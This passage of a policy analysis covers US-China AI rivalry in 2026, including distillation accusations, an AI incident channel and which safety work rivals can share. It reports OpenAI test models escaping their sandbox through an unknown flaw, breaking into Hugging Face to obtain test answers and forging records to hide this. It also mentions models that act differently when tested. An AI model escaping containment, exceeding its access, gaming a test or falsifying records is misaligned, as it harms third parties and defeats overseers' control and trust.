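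Bauschard also worries that if Chinese leaders thought the US was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while they still could. This is the security dilemma again, and it means a longer American lead could itself be dangerous.

The fourth premise is strongest if the main danger is coercion by a hostile government, because then it matters a great deal who leads. If the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, an American accident could be as bad as a Chinese one, and abandoning precautions to stay ahead increases the danger that the lead is supposed to reduce. It is also hard to assume that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, given their safety record in 2026, which includes the attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei.

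### Who should set the pace?

Others object to Amodei as the messenger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race encourages companies to cut corners, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place may well benefit from a general slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies also dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump on the grounds that a slowdown would help China.

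The conflict of interest is a good argument for letting public authorities set the pace, which Amodei partly accepts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

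Amodei's follow-up essay also answers the objection that regulating AI at home helps China. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To hold China back, he supports three bills on chip exports and security. He also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this but thinks Anthropic's own precautions are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence and that the company's success pushes others to race.

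### Does anyone take restraint as a sign of good intent?

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as a threat. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The commerce ministry also criticised the essay, Stan reported, and the foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

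This reaction is not surprising given what the essay says. Amodei's plan is not good evidence of American restraint, because a US bent on dominance could also adopt it, slowing down while chip controls kept China further behind. We therefore can't infer from the reaction how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown that came without new restrictions on China. The US government hasn't offered such a slowdown. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would limit its ability to catch up.

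Some Chinese developers have their own version of the "China will win" argument. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on if he stopped. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He takes AI's power seriously and expects it to match his own skills within a year.

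American officials have shown no more trust in Chinese rules. The 2025 Action Plan directed CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and much of what those rules require fits that description. In September 2026 Trump defended his dislike of guardrails by claiming that China shared it. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for development that is "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

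No official in either government appears to have publicly described the other country's domestic AI rules as a sign of good intent. That may be partly because both countries wrote their rules for domestic reasons rather than as concessions to each other. California wanted to protect the public from its own companies, and the Chinese government wanted to control what its citizens read.

Moonshot's decision came closer, because people outside China would benefit if Kimi were worse at hacking. But Moonshot is a company, and American officials could not tell whether the Chinese government had encouraged the decision. Six weeks earlier, American agencies had also accused Moonshot of copying American models, so officials were reluctant to praise it.

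## Do disputes over copied models and cyberattacks crowd out cooperation?

Three American agencies made their accusation against Moonshot on 8 September 2026, in an advisory that also named five other Chinese companies. Twelve days later, the two governments held their first official AI talks in more than two years. In July, an American company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to work out what happened. So far, the dispute over copying has mostly not made cooperation harder, and the evidence that the shared danger from such attacks has made it easier is weaker than it first appears.

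### How one model copies another

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains a second model, the "student", to produce the good ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer never gets the original model's weights, so the student is an imitation and usually a weaker one.

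Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

Training on a fairly small number of another model's answers can improve a model a lot. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. Copied answers help mainly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write software and use tools. They can't replace the trillions of words of text from which a large model first learns.

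### Why it is hard to prove

Someone who can examine only the finished model can look for signs of copying, such as a Chinese model that calls itself Claude. These signs don't prove deliberate copying, because the web is full of chatbot text and a model trained on it can produce similar text. DeepSeek gave roughly this explanation in 2025, when reviewers of its R1 paper asked about OpenAI's models.

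The owner of the original model has better evidence, because it can see who sent the questions. In February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

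Other companies published less. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House committee on China. Anthropic later raised its count to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

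Even good records of the questions show only that someone collected answers, not what they did with them. The best evidence of that is in the training data of the suspected copy, which the accused companies keep private. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT. Outsiders had little chance of establishing this if OpenAI couldn't yet do so.

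### The accusation of 8 September

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers and grey-market go-betweens known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also alleged that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

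The agencies said all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it, and the advisory includes no evidence of such awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* took the agencies to mean that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

Some of the details are careless. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the list can't be right as written. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away for others to build on.

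These mistakes don't clear the companies. The charge of heavy, covert querying fits what Anthropic had already published. The public evidence supports the agencies' larger claim, that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, less well. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total, though they might be the most valuable part. The agencies also said Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so any copying probably happened in the last five weeks of K3's development.

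China denied the charges the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry also called for more US–China cooperation on AI.

The advisory asked American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the stolen answers less useful. It imposed no penalties, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had said in July that sanctions and the Entity List, the US export blacklist, would be "on the table". The US does not appear to have used either against the six companies over distillation before the September talks. In October it told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, but copying may not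 have been the reason.

Just Security published a proposal to escalate in phases, using the Entity List, a new sanctions order and blacklists kept by the Treasury and the Pentagon. Z.ai's case gives some reason to doubt that blacklisting would stop the copying. The US put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

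### Is copying a safety problem?

American companies and officials say that unauthorised distillation is dangerous as well as dishonest. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The White House warned in an April memo that copiers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported.

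Distillation can plausibly copy a model's skills without its safeguards. Someone collecting a model's answers to train another model has no use for its refusals of dangerous requests and will probably discard them, so the new model wouldn't learn when to refuse.

However, a developer can leave out safeguards without copying anyone. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's software exploit tasks, which could be a result of distillation, or Z.ai may not have trained it to refuse them. A copier can also collect few dangerous answers from a well-guarded model, although general programming skill carries over to hacking. K3's results in the American and British hacking tests, published the same week that the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, were comparatively weak. This suggests that if Moonshot did copy Fable, it did not copy its hacking ability very well.

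The better safety argument, as with chip controls, is about time. Copying probably helps Chinese developers catch up sooner, which leaves defenders fewer months to repair software. Distillation is therefore a real safety concern, but the evidence that companies broke their suppliers' terms is much stronger than the evidence that they made the world more dangerous. CyberScoop adds that the American companies face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work, so Chinese officials have an easy reply to the charge of theft.

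### Who may use the strongest models

The alleged copiers needed false accounts partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned, and access to Mythos was even more limited.

Lee says Beijing first saw the Mythos restrictions as hype or a pretext. Later it wanted to negotiate about them. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* that analysts thought China's priorities for the talks included Mythos, US controls on releasing future models, and whether the US would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to China's own most powerful models, because Mythos had made them worry about hacking. Beijing objects to American limits as a way of holding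 China back, but it may adopt similar ones for much the same reasons the Americans give.

By September the Chinese complaint was about fairness. A blog linked to state media criticised Anthropic and insisted that limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). China has some support for this view. At the UN Security Council that month, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported.

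Attacks that Americans attribute to China can lead to tighter limits. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic did not comment, and other outlets don't seem to have confirmed the story. If true, the incident affected customers everywhere but did not stop the two governments from planning talks.

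An earlier case had just as little visible effect on diplomacy. In November 2025, Anthropic said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The announcement came two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to their truce in Busan, and the truce held.

### A danger that neither government intended

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of OpenAI models' hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their programming tools and used it to get out of the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke into its systems to get them.

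When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. Readers could not tell whether a criminal, a government or a laboratory was responsible until five days later. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those days assuming that the US government had attacked it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it, and blocked the work. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Eight weeks later the US government accused Z.ai of building its models with copied American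 data.

CAISI's testers were worried that GLM-5.2 would handle exploits, but that is probably also why it was useful to Hugging Face. Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". AI companies can let trusted defenders past the safeguards, as OpenAI soon did for Hugging Face, but a small company under attack on a Saturday night may not have time to apply for access.

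The episode also complicated American policy on Chinese models. The Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models at the time, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A ban that covered GLM-5.2 would have taken away the tool the victim found most useful. Later that week the White House defended open models in general and condemned only large-scale, covert copying. The attack may have influenced that position, as may the many American companies that had started using cheap Chinese models.

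### Did the incidents bring the two sides to the table?

The attack on Hugging Face did not cause the September talks, which Chen's sources described as an outcome of the Beijing summit. By May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited this as a reason to put AI on the summit's agenda. The attack did not obviously speed up the talks either. In May, Bessent said meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after 18 weeks.

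The attack may have changed the focus of the talks. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". By early September, according to Chen, the US wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Two weeks later, the US proposed the incident channel. A system for reporting accidents makes more sense as a response to runaway agents than to criminals with a stolen model.

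China's public position also changed. Its internet regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", which Chinese officials in Geneva had treated as almost theoretical. The warning came around the same time that OpenAI and outside researchers revealed, in late August, that the agents had forged records to hide what they had done. Singer told Chen that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the US regulated its most advanced models strictly enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

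The attack probably made an incident channel easier to justify in both capitals, but the two governments might well have agreed to one without it. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major achievement for Xi's visit to Washington, so they had a reason to agree on something whatever happened in July. Triolo had also called for crisis channels in May, in response to Mythos.

The accusations did not prevent talks. The White House memo came out three weeks before the May summit, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that it could complicate Trump's trip. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*, but the summit went ahead. Preparations for the September talks also went ahead after Bessent threatened sanctions in July.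 On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", but the talks in New York still took place.

These accusations carried no penalties, and China responded only with statements. When the Pentagon added to its blacklist in June, a step with practical consequences, China retaliated within two weeks. Sanctions on Alibaba or DeepSeek would be a much harder test of whether the talks can survive the dispute over copying.

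The dispute could still limit what the talks achieve. Washington wanted to raise distillation in New York, but neither government mentioned it in the texts they published that week. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that it could come up at future meetings. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended leaving access to American models and export controls out of the talks, so that officials could focus on shared technical dangers. That works for a channel between governments, but less well for the American idea that laboratories should warn each other about attacks, because the US government has also asked its companies to treat six of China's leading developers as thieves and to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers. An engineer at Moonshot who received a warning from Anthropic would have some reason to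 doubt it.

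## Which safety work can rivals share without losing an advantage?

Sharing much of the technical work on AI safety could give away an advantage, because knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more capable or reveal how capable it already is. For example, if Anthropic warned Moonshot about a runaway agent, a Moonshot engineer who believed the warning could learn roughly what the agent can do, which Anthropic might rather keep secret.

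Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This training makes the model less likely to explain how to build a bomb. It also makes the model much better at following instructions, so a developer that taught the method to a rival for safety reasons would help the rival build a better product.

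American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal publicly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China became the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers in 2017 and kept that position, although Americans wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors. Governments and leading companies risk more by sharing than academics do.

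### How risky is each kind of work?

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of cooperation. Verification means ways to check a claim about a model or a data centre. Protocols are shared written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They rated each area on four risks:

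| Area | Advances dangerous AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

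Protocols are rated the most suitable for rivals to share because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. Infrastructure is rated the least suitable because a computer cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, and a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software. No area is rated above moderate for suitability.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, supported by examples rather than measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation. An exchange could be safe because it contains nothing useful, so the table can't show which area the two governments should choose. The rating for verification applies to research on methods, and letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre would be much riskier.

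### What do both countries say they fear?

Cooperation also requires a shared concern. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers who read both languages labeled 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two of them then independently judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

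One study found strong overlap between the United States and China on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting many groups about it and using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, disclosure and controls on inputs such as computing power. The two countries therefore agreed most about ordinary product quality and little about the controls needed to limit AI training.

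The study is a little old. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. A later draft of China's 2024 safety standard dropped its mention of chemical and biological weapons, but the country's voluntary framework of 2025 covers them. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the topics the two countries agree on aren't necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss. They suggest that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and leave commercial product safety to standards bodies.

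### A lock for the other side's bomb

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had a reason to share them because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans, but explaining the locks might reveal how American warheads worked. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing was possible because both countries clearly benefited and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

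The US was less willing to share the locks later, when they were more complicated. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the US had decided not to share them with Pakistan, and that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a hidden off switch. Chinese officials have had similar suspicions about Nvidia's chips. So a country may refuse a safety device even when its rival is willing to share it.

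Nuclear weapon locks are a poor precedent for sharing AI safeguards, for two reasons. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but the training that makes an AI model safer often makes it more useful too. The Soviet government also controlled all its own warheads, so it could keep the locks on them, whereas a Chinese company could publish the weights of a model with an American safeguard built in, and users could then remove it. The comparison works better for tools that stay outside the model, such as software that monitors an AI agent and cuts off its internet access.

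### Incident reports

After the May 2026 summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed limits on what an incident channel should carry. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would restrict it to technical facts about sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Reports would be voluntary. Intelligence, attacks by a state, and arguments about who was to blame would be handled elsewhere.

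The country that receives a report gains time to protect its networks, and the sender can explain an accident before it looks like an attack. But the sender also admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and the receiver's reply could reveal which of its networks are exposed and how quickly its defenders work.

Bucknall and colleagues put incident standards among the low-risk protocols. A blank report form is low-risk, but a completed one can reveal much more. The two governments could agree, without disclosing anything, that reports should include the time of the incident, the systems affected and how to block the AI agent involved. But China would have learned from a completed report on the July attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's models could find an unknown software flaw and use it to escape from a test.

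In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", including discussing incidents that are already public. The Hugging Face attack would be a good choice now that OpenAI has published its account. Neither government would lose much by discussing it, and they could find out whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control".

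In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose routine exchanges and a joint review after each incident, modelled on the regular talks in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. Regular use would also help the two sides communicate faster. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, by which time an AI agent could have done most of its damage.

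Voluntary incident reports are easy to agree to because they require little of either government. But either government can leave out the incidents that embarrass it most, and the other may never find out.

### Methods for testing models

The Carnegie Endowment compares testing AI models to crash-testing cars, and recommends that official talks start with how to test for extreme risks. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, said at the event China Daily covered that testers need ways to judge whether people could lose control of a model, and to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test. He said they also need sandboxes, the closed computer environments used for tests, that models can't escape. OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox in July, so American companies would have as much to learn from a better design as Chinese ones.

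Other testing methods are harder to share. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance or they will underestimate the danger, and the techniques for doing this can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later put this in the standing instructions of some models. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test of a dangerous skill gives a target to anyone who wants to build a model with that skill.

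A sensible exchange would therefore include sandbox designs, tests for deception and the software that runs them, but leave out the scores and the best techniques for raising them. Britain's AI safety institute, for example, already gives away its testing software, Inspect. Sharing scores could make the race riskier, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The side with weaker tests would gain more from sharing. China probably had the weaker tests a few years ago, but Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks now resemble Anthropic's, which suggests the gap is no longer large.

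Publishing a method is also simpler than sharing it privately. American researchers who work with a Chinese partner may have to check sanctions lists and the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. Z.ai is on the US export blacklist, so its engineers could more easily read an American paper than get private help from the researchers behind it. However, publishing a method also makes it available to criminals.

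### Results on biological misuse

Both governments have good reason to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, because a disease could spread to either country. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong" overlap in the two countries' concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but differences in how each approached the problem. The American documents focused on how much more a model would help an attacker than the internet already does. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models produced forbidden content, and listed hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography.

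Results from the two approaches are hard to compare. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass a content test and still help a skilled user solve a difficult laboratory problem. If the two countries exchanged results without first agreeing on what to measure, each could wrongly conclude that the other's models were safe.

Detailed results are also dangerous. An attacker who saw a list of the questions that a model answered too well would know what to ask it. The questions might also reveal which diseases a government is studying and where it thinks its defences are weak. Suspicion is already high, because the US has questioned whether China complies with the treaty banning biological weapons, and China has made similar accusations about American laboratories.

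Officials could reduce these risks by sharing conclusions and keeping the test questions secret. CAISI did something like this when it published its overall finding on how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 handled biological questions, but Z.ai had already released the weights. If CAISI had been able to test the model and warn Z.ai privately before release, the company could have strengthened the safeguards. The US would have benefited from a safer model in circulation, and Z.ai would have avoided an embarrassing report. The US would have revealed only a rough idea of what its testers look for.

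China could not easily do the same for American models, because the leading American companies keep their weights private. A fair exchange would need some form of controlled access, perhaps a secure system that hides the model's weights from the testers and the test questions from the developer. Researchers have built early versions that keep the questions private.

### Checking a limit on training

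If the two governments agreed to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, each would want proof that the other was complying. Verification tests a specific claim, so in principle it needn't reveal much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory but used only sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight.

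Inspectors could use three main sources of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would expose | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip records** | Who owns the chips and where they are | Total computing power and suppliers | Keep some chips off the records |
| **Inspections** | How many chips are in a building and how they are connected | Security systems and weaknesses in the hardware | Train at an undeclared site |
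| **On-chip mechanisms** | How long chips ran and how many worked together | Details of the chip's design | Tamper with the chip or hide a backdoor in the mechanism |

Inspectors can't tell from records and a chip count whether a company is training a new model or running an old one for customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would then compare the fingerprints on a random sample of chips with the developer's account of its work.

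The sample could be fairly small. If a share *f* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of *n* chips would have about a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of including at least one of them. If one chip in 100 took part, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, even at a site with over 100,000 chips, like Huawei's in Horinger.

But inspecting a sample of registered chips cannot reveal a training run on unregistered ones. If 5% of the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis estimates have reached China were unregistered, they would equal about 50,000 H100s, twice the number of older chips that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Satellites could help find a hidden site but are poor at measuring one. Epoch AI's range for Horinger, based partly on satellite images, has a top figure nearly four times the bottom one.

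On-chip mechanisms could show more about how a company uses its chips, but Bucknall and colleagues say the technology is still at an early stage. It would also have to withstand physical tampering. Officials in each country would distrust a reporting device designed in the other, whether an American one inside Chinese chips or one from Huawei. The researchers suggest developing the mechanisms in public, rewarding anyone who finds a flaw, and making some of them independent of the chip's design.

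Each country would learn whether the other was keeping to the limit. In exchange, China would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones, and the US would have to reveal the layout and security of the data centres its lead depends on, information that a saboteur could use. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so even if verification were perfect, the two governments would have to renegotiate a lower limit from time to time.

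James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, said at the event in Washington that arms control was not the right framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He is probably right about a treaty now, but joint research on verification could supply some of the missing data. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped their governments bring into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. The United States and China could do similar research without accepting limits on AI.

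### Do unofficial talks lead anywhere?

Scientists and former officials have discussed many of these exchanges in Track II talks. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they recommended work on verification.

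The scientists' words are hard to find in official agreements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the dialogues' statements alongside the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed a few days after the Ditchley statement. The declaration also warns of misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't include the spending target. The Chinese standard that mentions AI copying itself and deceiving people seems closer to the red lines, but it came out in February 2024, before the Beijing meeting. The scientists and the officials were probably drawing on the same ideas.

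The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It has produced an agreed glossary of AI terms, which can help officials understand what the other side means. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a participant for seven years, discussed shared concerns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. The dialogue's subject also includes the governments' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but that statement followed an earlier Western commitment, so Chinese officials didn't need scholars to suggest it.

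The incident channel is the most likely case of influence. Lawfare published an argument for AI hotlines that quoted the scientists' Beijing statement, and researchers at several think tanks made similar proposals before the governments acted. Days before the announcement, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre behind the talks with Brookings called for clear reporting rules and regular meetings between officials and technical experts (China Daily, *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). The governments' published texts include neither. The general idea of a channel may have come partly from unofficial talks, though no public document proves it.

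Critics say the participants in Track II talks lack power. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* calls these talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. Chan likewise thinks official talks matter because they give people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. No leading developer appears to have publicly adopted the Ditchley spending target, which supports the critics' view.

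Defenders can reply that unofficial talks continue when official ones stop. When China cut military contacts over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change, according to ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through that dispute and two changes of American president. Some participants in unofficial diplomacy also have access to leaders. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, discussed AI with Xi in 2023, a few months before Xi and Biden agreed to official talks. But Chinese scholars close to the government may not be free to disagree with it, so Americans may mistake the official position for independent advice.

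Siddiqui and colleagues think the Track II statements show that the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for and where to draw red lines. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, so this is partly a judgment on his own organisation's work. Their view also depends on officials accepting what scientists have accepted, and officials have to consider how a red line would disadvantage their own companies and armed forces. One way to narrow this gap is to bring the experts into the official talks. Godek and Elmgren propose working groups that include technical officials and people from industry, which might also address the lack of technical expertise that weakened the Geneva meeting.

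## Do international AI bodies bring the two countries together?

The US and China have both signed several statements in larger forums, but since 2025 they have handled practical AI matters directly with each other, partly because the Trump administration opposes giving any international body authority over AI. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who takes part in the unofficial scientists' dialogues, asked the UN Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two days later the US and China announced their own incident channel outside the UN.

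### Who signed what

| Date and forum | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024, UN General Assembly | Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Drafted it | Co-sponsored it |
| May 2024, Seoul | Ministers' statement on AI safety | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| July 2024, UN General Assembly | Resolution on helping poorer countries develop and use AI | Co-sponsored it | Drafted it |
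| February 2025, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| February 2026, UN General Assembly | Appointment of a scientific panel on AI | Voted against | Voted for |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Leaders' declaration on AI | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026, UN Security Council | None (a briefing on frontier AI) | Opposed global governance | Called for it |

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration promised joint research but set no limits on AI. Britain had invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed even though the US had widened its chip controls two weeks earlier. Two weeks after the declaration, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

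In 2024 the US and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. China's resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", the sort of language Chinese officials use to criticize US chip controls. The US could co-sponsor it and still keep its controls because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

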